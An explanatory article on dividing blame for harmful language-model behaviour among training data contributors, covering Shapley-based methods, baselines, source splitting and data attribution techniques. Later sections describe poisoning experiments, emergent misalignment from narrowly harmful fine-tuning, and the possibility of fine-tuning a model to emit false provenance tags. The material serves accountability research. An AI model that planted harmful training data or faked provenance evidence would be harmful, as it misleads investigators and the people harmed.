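# Allocating responsibility for harmful model behaviour among training data contributors

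## Credit, blame and the Shapley value

A large language model learns to produce text from examples, which come from a great many people and, increasingly, from other AI systems. Some of these people wrote web pages years before anyone planned the model, while others answered questions for pay or chatted with an earlier model. If the finished model gives dangerous medical advice, a victim, a court or the company behind it may ask whose data led to the advice, and who should pay or put it right. Allocating responsibility among training data contributors means dividing that burden among the people, firms and AI systems whose data or labels were used in training.

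The Shapley value is the usual candidate for calculating each contributor's share of responsibility. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split the proceeds of joint work, and machine learning researchers have used it since 2019 to work out how much credit each data contributor deserves. The formula rests on assumptions about fair division that its users chose with gains in mind, so it may not suit harms, even though dividing a harm can look like the same calculation with the sign changed.

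### How a model's data comes together

Most developers (the organisations that choose the data, train the model and release it) keep their training data private. Even companies that let anyone download their models usually withhold the data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that "open weights does not mean open data". Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a rare exception, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the models' training data stage by stage.

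Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, made up 76.1% of them, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code from GitHub 6.89%. Most contributors at this stage are web authors, researchers and programmers who never dealt with the developer. The developer still decides much of what is used and how often. The Olmo team's first filters removed 84.6% of 252.6 billion web documents, and the team later allowed the best-rated text to appear up to seven times.

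Next came midtraining, a shorter stage that used about 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and reasoning. Roughly 58% of this material was synthetic (written or rewritten by AI models), and it included reasoning traces from other companies' models, including Google's Gemini. Synthetic data can have several layers of contributors. For *It's All Training* (2026), the company PleIAs and its academic partners trained two helper models on the output of a stronger one, then used the helpers to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. An error in that corpus could come from a Wikipedia editor, the stronger model, a helper model or the people who designed the process.

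Post-training, the last stage, turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning uses preference data, which are pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers and receives a score for them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown of Olmo 3's data for the first two steps: 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the fine-tuning examples came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and about 7,000 came from the volunteer project OpenAssistant. Commercial developers often buy this kind of data from data vendors, firms that sell data or annotation work. The vendors recruit annotators, who label, rank or write examples, usually for pay and under instructions.

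Responsibility should not be divided among training stages by volume of text, because a small stage can have a large effect. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model used 23.7 terabytes of text in pretraining and 0.18 terabytes in post-training. Midtraining added less than 2% to that model's token count, and the model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. This is a gain in ability rather than a harm, but nothing suggests that harmful behaviour takes more text to learn than mathematics does.

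### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a vendor sells a developer a set of medical questions and answers, some with wrong doses, and the developer's model later repeats a wrong dose to a patient. Calling the vendor responsible could mean four different things.

Causation concerns whether the model would have given the dose without this data. Fault is a failure to meet a duty, such as knowingly selling bad answers or skipping checks that the contract required. Liability concerns who has to pay the patient. Accountability is wider than payment. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes it as having to justify one's decisions and face the consequences, which for a model may include withdrawing and retraining it.

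Causing a harm, being at fault, being liable and being able to repair the harm often fall to different parties. A blogger whose joke about doses ended up in the training data helped to cause the harm without being at fault. A vendor who supplied bad answers is at fault, but caused no harm if the developer caught and deleted them. Liability can differ from both causation and fault, because some legal systems apply joint and several liability, under which the victim may recover the whole loss from any one responsible party. That party must then seek a contribution from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, discuss whether this rule treats each defendant as fully to blame. They think it more reasonable to say that the law weighs considerations besides blame. Often only the developer can make the repair, whoever supplied the data.

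The research literature uses "responsibility", "blame" and "accountability" inconsistently. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use "responsibility" in a causal sense, so a voter in an election won 11–0 is less responsible for the result than a voter in one won 6–5. Their "blame" also depends on what the person knew. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate the "accountability" of each training stage as a causal effect, meaning how the model's behaviour would have differed without that stage's updates. By contrast, *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites a framework in which causality is only one of nine factors, alongside others such as role, knowledge, foreseeability, capability and intent.

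A Shapley calculation on training data gives each source a causal share, the part of a harm assigned to it without regard to fault. This share is still useful for allocating responsibility. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) reports widespread agreement that causal relevance is a necessary condition of responsibility. A causal share alone, however, is not enough to establish responsibility.

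### Marginal contributions and the Shapley value

The Shapley calculation divides an increase in a harm score among sources. A harm score measures how often or how badly a trained model shows the undesired behaviour, for instance the percentage of test questions that it answers harmfully. The increase is relative to a baseline model or dataset. A source is all the data from one contributor, treated as one unit.

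In an invented example, a developer can add two sources to a model's training data. Source A contains forum posts with bad medical advice, and source B contains examples that teach the model to answer without hedging. The baseline model answers 5% of the test questions harmfully. Adding A alone raises this to 15%, an increase of 10 points. Adding B alone changes nothing, since answering without hedging does no harm when the advice is sound. Adding both raises it to 35%, 30 points above the baseline.

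A source's marginal contribution is the change in the harm score when it joins a given set of other sources. For A, this is 10 points on its own and 30 if it joins B. The simplest way to get a single number is leave-one-out, which means removing the source from the full dataset, retraining the model and recording the difference. Removing A lowers the score by 30 points and removing B lowers it by 20. These figures sum to 50, although the total harm is 30, because both include the 20 points that arise only when A and B are combined.

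The Shapley value is a source's marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the sources could be added. With n sources there are n! orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), and the value of source i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

The sum runs over all orders. P is the set of sources before i in a given order, and v(S) is how much training on the set S raises the harm score above the baseline. With two sources, there are only two orders.

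| | Source A | Source B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B first, then A | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Shapley value (average) | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Leave-one-out | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Leave-one-out can also err in the other direction. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game in which three players produce 7, 11 and 14 alone but only 25 together, because their contributions overlap. The Shapley values are about 5.3, 8.3 and 11.3, which add up to 25. Leave-one-out on the same figures gives 2, 4 and 7, which leaves nearly half the total unassigned.

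What recommends the Shapley value over other averages is a theorem. It is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms, at once:

- Null player: a source that changes nothing, whichever others it joins, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two sources that make the same difference to every set of the others get equal shares.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two scores, each source's share is the sum of its shares under the two.
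- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole of what there is to divide.

### From sharing profit to sharing blame

Two papers from 2019 applied the Shapley value to training data, both with the aim of paying people for their data. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, were building a data market with a large American hospital. Patients would submit part of their medical records, analysts would pay to train a model on them, and the market needed a way to divide the money among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, expected that the law might treat personal data as property, which would then need a fair price. Their method, Data Shapley, usually divides the model's accuracy among the sources of data. Calculating the shares exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of the sources, so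 much of the later work has gone into approximations, including *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), which avoids retraining.

Economists have long used the Shapley value to divide burdens such as the cost of shared facilities, as Friedenberg and Halpern point out. But unlike web authors whose work becomes training data, the users of a shared facility chose to take part. It is unclear whether axioms chosen for dividing a gain also suit dividing a harm.

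The null player axiom protects contributors less than one might think, although it looks the safest of the four because nobody should answer for a harm that their data did not affect. Source B in the example does no harm alone, and its supplier could have tested it thoroughly and found nothing. B is still not a null player, because it adds 20 points once A is present, and B's supplier may never have heard of A. A profit-sharing scheme would pay B's supplier for a combination that somebody else thought of, whereas a blame-sharing scheme holds them partly responsible for it. The axiom also assigns no blame to a vendor who planted harmful examples that happened to have no effect. That seems right for deciding who compensates the victims, but wrong for deciding whether to buy from that vendor again.

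The difficulty is plainer with symmetry, which gives two sources with identical effects identical shares, even if one contributor made an honest mistake and the other acted out of malice. Friedenberg and Halpern can keep a form of symmetry for blame only because the quantity they divide includes what people believed and what it would have cost them to act otherwise. In one of their examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone wanted passed. Two members both voted no and held the same beliefs about their colleagues, but changing her vote would have cost one of them 2,000 units and the other only 500. Their degrees of blame are about 0.073 and 0.120 respectively. A harm score records only what the model does, so it leaves out beliefs and costs. One could try to build them in, but it seems cleaner to leave the score as something an outsider can measure again, accept that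 the result is a causal share, and bring in fault as a separate step.

Linearity means that if the harm score adds up results on medical and legal questions, the shares for each can be calculated separately, and a patient's claim can be settled before the legal shares are known. But reporting only the total can hide harm. Suppose a source raises harmful medical answers by 10 points and lowers abusive language by 10 points. Its share of the combined score is zero. A financial gain in one market can offset a loss in another, but a reduction in abuse towards other people does not help a patient who took the wrong dose. Linearity also doesn't help when harm is not a sum. If a regulator objects only to increases above 20 points, and A and B exceed that limit together but not alone, they share the violation equally, even though the points divide two to one.

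Friedenberg and Halpern replace linearity with a condition that is easier to defend for blame. If a party contributes at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another, it should get at least as large a share in the first. Together with symmetry and efficiency, this condition also uniquely determines the Shapley value, so the formula stays the same.

Efficiency, which requires blame to add up to the harm, matters more than the other three axioms because only the Shapley value satisfies it along with them. The Banzhaf index, a related measure that weights every set of other sources equally, also satisfies those three, and with three or more sources it is not a constant multiple of the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou's claim that the three fix the formula up to a constant is therefore too strong. Anyone who doubts the efficiency requirement loses the main reason to prefer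 the Shapley value.

There is a good case for requiring the shares of blame to add up to the total harm. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen on a lake where overfishing by any ten of them kills all the fish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish and does the same. Together they kill the fish, though hardly any of them makes a difference individually. Triantafyllou and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with four agents who all acted badly. A measure that considers one agent at a time, much as leave-one-out does, assigned more blame than there was harm when one agent could have prevented the harm, and no blame when it would have taken two.

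One objection to the Shapley value is that a group's responsibility may not divide among its members, any more than the flavour of a stew divides among its ingredients. Friedenberg and Halpern themselves mention this argument, which the philosopher David Cooper made in 1968. For example, Shapley splits equally the 20 points that A and B produce only in combination, but no measurement could show that an equal split is the true one. Another objection is that the method's properties may not suit every purpose. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes an argument that efficiency may be inessential when the aim is to remove harmful data. A developer cleaning a dataset needs only a ranking, whereas someone splitting a bill needs the shares to add up to the total.

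A more serious problem arises when data sources are the only participants in the calculation. Efficiency then assigns them all of the harm and leaves none for the developer's choice of training method. In *Who's responsible?*, Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) criticised Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou had invented, for this omission. They had in mind a program for sharpening blurred photographs that turned a pixelated Barack Obama into a white man. Some people blamed the program's training photographs and others blamed its design. Their remedy, Extended Shapley, adds the algorithm as a participant and compares it with a standard alternative. When they tested it on a gender classifier that performed unequally across demographic groups, the algorithm's design accounted for most of the disparity and the biased data for much less.

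Negative shares also cause problems. Ghorbani and Zou found that data from Nottingham, one of 22 British health centres, made a colon cancer predictor worse, so its value was negative. When the score measures harm, data that makes the model safer gets a negative share. If a model's harm score rose by 30 points and the developer's own safety examples get −15, the other sources must share 45 points, which is more than the actual harm. Friedenberg and Halpern avoid this by assuming that a larger group is never less to blame than a smaller one within it, but that isn't guaranteed for training data.

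Finally, efficiency conflicts with a property that most people would want in a system of blame, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call performance monotonicity. If an agent changes its conduct so that the joint result is as good or better, and the others stay as they were, its blame should not rise. They proved that no method can combine this property with efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition. Their proof concerns agents making decisions together, but the same thing can happen with data. Suppose B's supplier replaces its examples with a new set that raises the harm score by 24 points alone and by 28 together with A. The released model is now slightly safer, at 28 points instead of 30, yet B's Shapley share rises from 10 to 21, while A's falls from 20 to 7. B's share rises because of the harm score of a model trained on B alone, which nobody released. One can still defend that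 outcome, because the new examples are dangerous alone and the old ones were not.

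## Deciding what to measure and who counts as a contributor

A Shapley calculation needs a harm score, a baseline and a list of sources, and somebody has to choose all three before training the first comparison model. Each of these technical-looking choices can shift a large part of the blame from one contributor to another.

### Writing the harm score

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* notes that most work on Data Shapley divides a model's accuracy or loss on held-out test data among its training data sources. A negative value therefore means that a source made the model less accurate, not that it caused a particular misbehaviour. Fluent medical answers with a few wrong doses might raise a model's accuracy on a general test and still cause the model to repeat a wrong dose to a patient.

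*DIVINE* (2021) gives a small example of how one data point can greatly increase unfairness while only modestly reducing accuracy. A simple classifier fitted to five data points gets all five right and has an unfairness score of 0. After a sixth, misleading point is added, the refitted classifier still gets five of the six right, but its unfairness score rises to 1.

The remedy is to divide up a measure of the misbehaviour itself. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) measures undesirable behaviour in language models as the fraction of test items that trigger it. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) calculates Shapley values for error rates such as false positives, which it then uses to measure fairness. For the wrong doses, an investigator would collect questions about doses, write down what counts as a harmful answer, and let v(S) be the increase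 in the percentage of harmful answers over the baseline.

A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score for harmlessness, so an investigator may also want to measure helpfulness. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, consider a weighted sum of the two. Because semivalues are linear in the utility, the investigator can calculate contributors' shares for each measure separately and decide on the weights later.

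The scale matters too, even when everyone agrees on what counts as harm. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that stretching or squeezing a score can change the shares without changing the ranking of models. This is easy to check with the earlier example, where the rate of harmful answers was 5% at the baseline, 15% with source A, 5% with source B and 35% with both.

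| Scale for the harm score | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of harmful answers | 67% | 33% |
| Square of that percentage | 58% | 42% |
| Logarithm of that percentage | 78% | 22% |

Squaring the rate makes sense if high rates are disproportionately serious, and taking its logarithm makes sense if what matters is how many times the rate has doubled. All three scales rank the four models the same way. For harm to patients, the plain percentage seems the best default because it is proportional to the number of people who get a bad answer.

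Real datasets show the same sensitivity. Tamine and colleagues ranked training examples by their Shapley values under accuracy and under the F1 score, two standard measures of a classifier's quality, neither of which is wrong for the task. They compared the rankings with a correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). The correlation was 0.95 on one dataset but −0.47 on a credit dataset, where more pairs of examples swapped places than kept their order.

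This freedom can be abused. Diehl and Wilson show that someone who wants to favour a particular party can, with modest extra effort, search through a set of defensible scores and pick the one that suits that party best. The parties should therefore agree on the harm score, its scale and the test questions before anyone has seen a share, since the choice of questions can also affect the shares.

### Choosing the baseline

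The efficiency axiom requires the shares to add up to the difference between the released model and the baseline, so the baseline determines how much blame there is to divide. The baseline can also determine who gets most of the blame.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on web text and fine-tunes it on a vendor's medical examples, and the resulting model answers 35% of dose questions harmfully. A model trained on the web text alone answers 20% harmfully. An untrained model and a model trained only on the vendor's examples both produce gibberish, so their rate is 0%. Now suppose the developer corrects the bad advice in the data and retrains the model. Correcting only the vendor's examples lowers the rate from 35% to 10%, correcting only the web text lowers it to 30%, and correcting both lowers it to 5%.

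| Baseline | Web text | Vendor's examples | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model (0%) | 27.5 | 7.5 | 35 |
| Model before fine-tuning (20%) | outside the calculation | 15 | 15 |
| Same model trained on acceptable data (5%) | 5 | 25 | 30 |

If the baseline is an untrained model, the web authors carry most of the blame, largely because the model could not write a sentence without their text. That is true of almost any harmful text from a language model, so an investigator learns very little from it. The model before fine-tuning is a better baseline for a dispute among several fine-tuning vendors, who all start from the same pretrained model, but it leaves 20 of the 35 points unexplained.

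The third baseline comes closest to what people usually mean by blame, because it compares what each contributor supplied with what it should have supplied. The vendor's share rises to 25 because ordinary checked examples would have made the model safer than it was before fine-tuning, and the vendor's examples made it less safe. However, someone has to define acceptable data, which brings a standard of conduct into a calculation that is supposed to leave fault out. The investigator should therefore state the standard openly and avoid counting the same failing again when assessing fault.

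The Shapley formula also needs scores for very small sets of data, but scoring a language model trained on a few hundred sentences isn't meaningful. One convention treats any set below a certain size as if it had produced an untrained model. Diehl and Wilson found that varying this cutoff on a credit dataset could change the median data point's payout by about five times the average payout. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, suggest topping up small sets with uninformative data, such as examples with shuffled labels. The problem is milder when the calculation covers only fine-tuning, because even a small source is then added to a model that already works.

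### Splitting and merging sources

A list of sources depends on choices as well as on who supplied what. A vendor can trade through one company or several, and an investigator can count an annotation firm as one source or as 200 annotators. These choices change the shares of responsibility, even for contributors who had no part in them.

In the running example, A causes 10 points of harm alone, and B adds 20 once A is present. Suppose B's supplier splits its data between two subsidiaries.

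| | Source A | B's supplier in total |
|---|---|---|
| B is one source | 20 | 10 |
| B is split, and both halves are necessary for its effect | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| B is split, and either half is enough | 23.3 | 6.7 |

Lee and colleagues call this kind of splitting a shell company attack. Their concern is payment, where a larger share is welcome. They proved that, for data of one general kind, splitting raises the owner's expected total if

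U(s+3) − 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) − U(s) > 0

where U(s) is the average score of a model trained on s examples. Learning curves that level off smoothly usually meet this condition. A vendor facing blame on such a curve would do better to merge with other vendors than to split.

They also tried the attack on an image generator they had fine-tuned on 30 logos from each of four brands. Splitting the Google and Sprite logos into groups of 20 and 10 raised those two brands' royalties. They even received higher royalties than Vodafone for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

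Lee and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for each example and add up the values for each owner. They showed that this is the only method that satisfies their versions of the four Shapley axioms and a fifth, faithfulness, which requires that a group's total not depend on how the other data is grouped. As a side effect, an owner's share of the blame can depend on how much data they contributed. Suppose 20 points of harm appear only when all of 1,000 examples are present, 900 from A and 100 from B. If A and B are treated as two single sources, each gets 10 points, but if the values are calculated per example and added up, A gets 18 and B gets 2. The method also doesn't stop a contributor from shifting value by copying someone else's examples, which Lee and colleagues describe as an open problem.

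For most investigations, it is probably enough to fix the list of sources in advance and count everything under common control as one source. If a vendor employs many annotators, the investigator can work out the vendor's share first and then divide it among them, so that the vendor's staffing doesn't affect any other source's share.

### Whether to include the developer

Plain Data Shapley assigns all the blame to the data, because the data sources are its only participants and their shares must add up to the total harm. If a developer picks a reckless training method that doubles the harm from every set of sources, each source's share doubles, and the developer gets no share because it isn't a participant.

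The simplest correction is to add the developer as a participant and assign zero to any set that leaves the developer out. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) does this for the analyst who trains a model on purchased data. In its experiments, the analyst received the largest share, which grew as more data contributors joined. Applied to sources A and B, this rule gives the developer and A about 11.7 of the 30 points each, and B 6.7. This is a crude measure of blame because it holds the developer responsible simply for training a model. A careful developer and a careless one get the same share if their harm scores are the same.

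Extended Shapley, the method of Yona and colleagues, instead compares the developer's training method with a standard alternative, the reference method. Let v_D(S) be the harm from training on S with the developer's method, and v_R(S) the harm with the reference method. The shares must satisfy five axioms:

- Null player: a source that changes nothing under either method gets zero, and so does the developer if the two methods always give the same result.
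- Linearity: as in the ordinary Shapley value.
- Efficiency: the developer's share and the sources' shares add up to v_D(N), where N is the set of all sources.
- Symmetry: two sources with identical effects under both methods get equal shares.
- Equal treatment of method and data: if switching to the developer's method always has the same effect as adding a certain source, the developer and that source get equal shares.

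Only one rule satisfies all five. With n sources, the developer's share is

φ_D = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S|)! / (n+1)! ] × [ v_D(S) − v_R(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of the sources, including the empty set and the full set. In words, pick a size from 0 to n at random, pick a random set of that size, and take the average difference in harm between the two methods.

Yona and colleagues first considered treating the developer's algorithm and the standard one as equal participants, each with its own share of credit. They rejected this because a developer could rename the standard algorithm and receive half the credit for it. Under the final version, that developer receives none. Applied to blame, this means a developer who follows standard practice bears no responsibility for its method, however bad that practice may be.

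The formula can also assign the developer less than the harm it could have avoided. Suppose the reference method gives the same harm as the developer's method for A alone and B alone, but only 14 points for both together instead of 30. The developer could have avoided 16 points by using the reference method. Those 16 points arise only when A, B and the developer's method are combined, so the formula splits them equally among the three. The developer's share is therefore 16/3, or about 5.3, while A gets 17.3 and B gets 7.3.

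### Two tests of Extended Shapley

Yona and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to classify gender from photographs. Of the 1,000 training photographs, 21% showed women and 5% showed black people. The 800 test photographs had a more equal mix. The classifier was right 94% of the time overall, but it was 22.9 percentage points more accurate on white men than on black women, the largest gap between groups. They defined the score as one minus this gap and used a perfectly fair classifier, such as one that gives everybody the same answer, as the reference. They attributed 22.1 of the 22.9 points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the data.

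That result is weaker evidence against the algorithm than it seems. The reference is perfectly fair whatever the data, so the 22.1 points are the classifier's average gap over random subsets of the photographs. Most random subsets of an unbalanced collection are also unbalanced, so the calculation provides little evidence about what a balanced collection would have changed, which is what critics of biased data would ask. The classifier also used features from a neural network already trained on more than 200,000 celebrity faces, and the calculation treats that network, including its training data, as part of the algorithm. Yona and colleagues note that the algorithm's share might shrink under a score that combined fairness with accuracy.

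The second test was a simplified problem with three groups of data points, one of which was mislabelled in training. The reference method could only separate the classes with a straight line, which happened to ignore the bad labels, so it scored 1.0. The designer's more flexible method learned the bad labels and scored 0.8. Comparing the two methods directly would attribute the whole loss of 0.2 to the designer. Extended Shapley attributes less of it to the designer and gives the mislabelled points a much lower value than the others. This fits the intuition that the loss resulted from the combination of bad labels and a method flexible enough to learn them.

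The size of the difference depends on what counts as a source. The two methods give different results only when all three groups are present. If each group is one source, the full set has a weight of one quarter and the designer's share of the loss is 0.05. If each of many data points is a source, almost all random sets contain all three groups, and the designer's share approaches 0.2. Grouping the data differently can therefore change the designer's blame as well as the vendors'.

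Averaging over subsets can give the opposite result from comparing the finished models. In a test on ovarian cancer prediction, a random forest was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the reference, a logistic regression. The random forest still received positive credit because it did better on smaller sets of data. Similarly, a developer could be blamed for a method that made the released model safer.

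### Attributing behaviour to training stages

Zhang and colleagues leave contributors aside and ask how the finished model would have behaved without the updates from a given training stage, such as fine-tuning. The effect of a stage is

τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ′)

where γ measures behaviour on a test item x, θ stands for the finished model's parameters, and θ′ for the parameters it would have had without the stage. In their experiments γ is the log-probability of a given label. For the wrong doses it could be the log-probability of a harmful answer, so that a positive effect means that the stage made the harm more likely.

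Retraining without each stage would give θ′ directly, but it takes a lot of compute, so the estimator uses a record of the original training run to approximate the effect of removing each stage. Skipping one update immediately changes the parameters by a known amount. The estimator carries this change forward through every later update, allowing for the learning rate (the size of each step), momentum (the carry-over from earlier steps), weight decay (a pull towards smaller parameters) and the curvature of the loss. It then multiplies the final change in the parameters by the gradient of γ and adds up the results for all the updates in the stage.

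Zhang and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.98 for the three stages of a language model trained to detect toxic comments, but only 0.55 to 0.84 for a classifier of celebrity photographs. They also looked for the stages in which the comment model had learned to respond to mentions of religion. Retraining without the three highest-scoring stages weakened this tendency, and retraining without the two that had negative scores strengthened it.

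The method has trouble with harmful data that is spread thinly. When the researchers concentrated poisoned images in certain batches, those batches stood out clearly. When they mixed the images evenly throughout training, the scores no longer separated poisoned data from clean data. Errors can also grow quickly with the number of later updates, so in theory the estimates are least reliable for early stages such as pretraining.

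The score for a training stage can reflect choices by more than one party. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value partway through a run, the later updates received lower scores. A high score for fine-tuning on a vendor's examples may therefore reflect the examples, the developer's settings or both. The effects of the stages need not add up to the total harm, for the same reason that leave-one-out figures need not. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as definitive evidence of individual fault.

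### What each method can establish about the developer

| Method | Developer's share in the example with A and B | What an investigator can say |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Data Shapley | none | Nothing about the developer |
| Developer as a necessary participant | 11.7 | The harm required someone to train the model |
| Extended Shapley | 5.3 | The training method did more harm, averaged over sets of the data, than a named alternative |
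| Attribution to stages | no share | A particular stage, with its data and settings, made the behaviour more likely |

Extended Shapley is the most useful of these for dividing a fixed total, provided the reference method is one a competent developer would have used. A constant classifier does not qualify, because nobody would release it. Stage attribution is better suited to earlier in the investigation, when investigators are deciding where to look. It depends on the developer's cooperation, since only the developer is likely to have the record of the training run.

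Extended Shapley, as Yona and colleagues applied it, leaves out the choice of data, which may be the most important decision. If "method" means only the training algorithm, the sources bear responsibility for any harm from choices such as Olmo 3's filtering and repetition of web text. An investigator can avoid this by starting from the raw sources and counting filtering, repetition and safety checks as part of the method. The investigator would then compare the developer with one who applied ordinary checks to the same material. If those checks would have caught the wrong doses, responsibility for part of the harm shifts from the vendor to the developer, whatever the developer's legal position.

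## Tracing a harmful behaviour to its sources in language models

An investigator who has a harm score, a baseline and a list of sources still needs a shortlist, because calculating the shares exactly for just 20 sources would take more than a million training runs. Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples produced a given behaviour. Most rank the examples without retraining the model, and a high rank is only grounds for suspicion. The test of any finding is a retraining check, in which investigators remove or alter the suspected data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes.

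### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or slightly less. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the influence of a training example z on a behaviour φ as

I(z, φ) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, and φ is a numerical measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a wrong dose. L is the model's loss, or prediction error, on z. Training on z moves the parameters in the direction that lowers this loss, and the influence is positive if that change makes the wrong dose more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the rest of the data only weakly constrains the parameters.

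With n training examples, removing z changes φ by about −I/n. An influence function therefore estimates the leave-one-out effect of a single example with little compute, but even a perfect estimate would have the same faults as leave-one-out. Adding up the influences of a source's examples also misses any harm that appears only when many of them occur together.

The influence function formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of language models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the usual fixes move the result away from the leave-one-out effect. The Hessian of a large model is also too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. To see how much this matters, Sindlinger's team trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact.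 They confirmed that the models had learned it from those sentences, then checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

The classic influence function can perform poorly at finding planted harmful data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, the researchers mixed a few harmful examples into a large harmless dataset and fine-tuned Llama 2 on the mixture. On average, only 0.1% of the influence function's ten highest-ranked examples were harmful, compared with 99.6% for the researchers' own method, which compares the model's internal activations and their gradients. Such large gaps between methods do not hold reliably across tests. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to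 them on others.

### Probes and AI judges

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a direction in the space of activations that separates texts that show a trait, such as malice, from texts that don't. An investigator can score each training example by how far its activations lie along that direction.

Kowal and colleagues show that a probe is a heavily simplified influence function. They start by replacing φ with the strength of a concept in the activations, v · a(x), where v is the probe's direction. They call the result Concept Influence. Next they ignore the curvature of the loss by setting H to the identity matrix. They do the same with a second matrix, which describes how a parameter change caused by one text affects the activations on another. This leaves approximately

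v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

where x is a training prompt, y is the training answer and y′ is the answer the model would have given anyway. Dropping y′ gives the simplest probe score, v · a(x, y). Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 142 seconds with the difference formula and 57 seconds with the simplest probe. The saving has a price, because the simplest probe also gives high scores to examples that match what the model already does and so teach it very little.

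To test these methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on datasets that were half harmless and half bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mistaken mathematics. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples misbehaves more broadly. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining lowered the models' scores for "evil" in every case. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions throughout. The probes were competitive when the bad data resembled the test questions, but the simplest one sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the harmful examples did not resemble evil behaviour.

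One example suggests why tracing a concept can work better than tracing a single output. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Concept Influence linked it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

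An AI judge is another language model that reads each training example and rates how likely it is to teach the behaviour. This method needs no access to the trained model, so it is useful to an outsider who has only the data. A judge can easily spot a wrong dose, but it has little evidence to use when an example's effect isn't visible in its text.

### Provenance built into training

A developer can also prepare for an investigation before training starts. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each dataset a tag and train the model on two versions of every example. One is the ordinary prompt and answer, and the other adds a debug marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. When the developer later adds the marker to a prompt, the model answers and then outputs a tag.

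In tests with five datasets and two models, the tags were right about 96% of the time on new questions from the same datasets. When a question required knowledge from two sources, both correct tags appeared among ten sampled answers more than 99% of the time.

However, a correct tag does not prove that the dataset caused the answer. A small separate classifier, trained only to recognise the datasets from their text, was right 98% of the time in the main test. If two vendors sell similar medical questions, a tag may show only which vendor's questions the new question more closely resembles. Mo and colleagues note that the method cannot be applied to a finished model, that nobody knows whether it works with millions of sources, and that someone could fine-tune a model to output false tags. A developer in a dispute with a vendor would have the access and a motive to do this.

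### The retraining check

Documents that closely match a harmful behaviour do not necessarily cause it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found activation patterns that control emergent misalignment. Strengthening one of them made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers 62% of the time. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these patterns, and many of the highest-ranked were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did.

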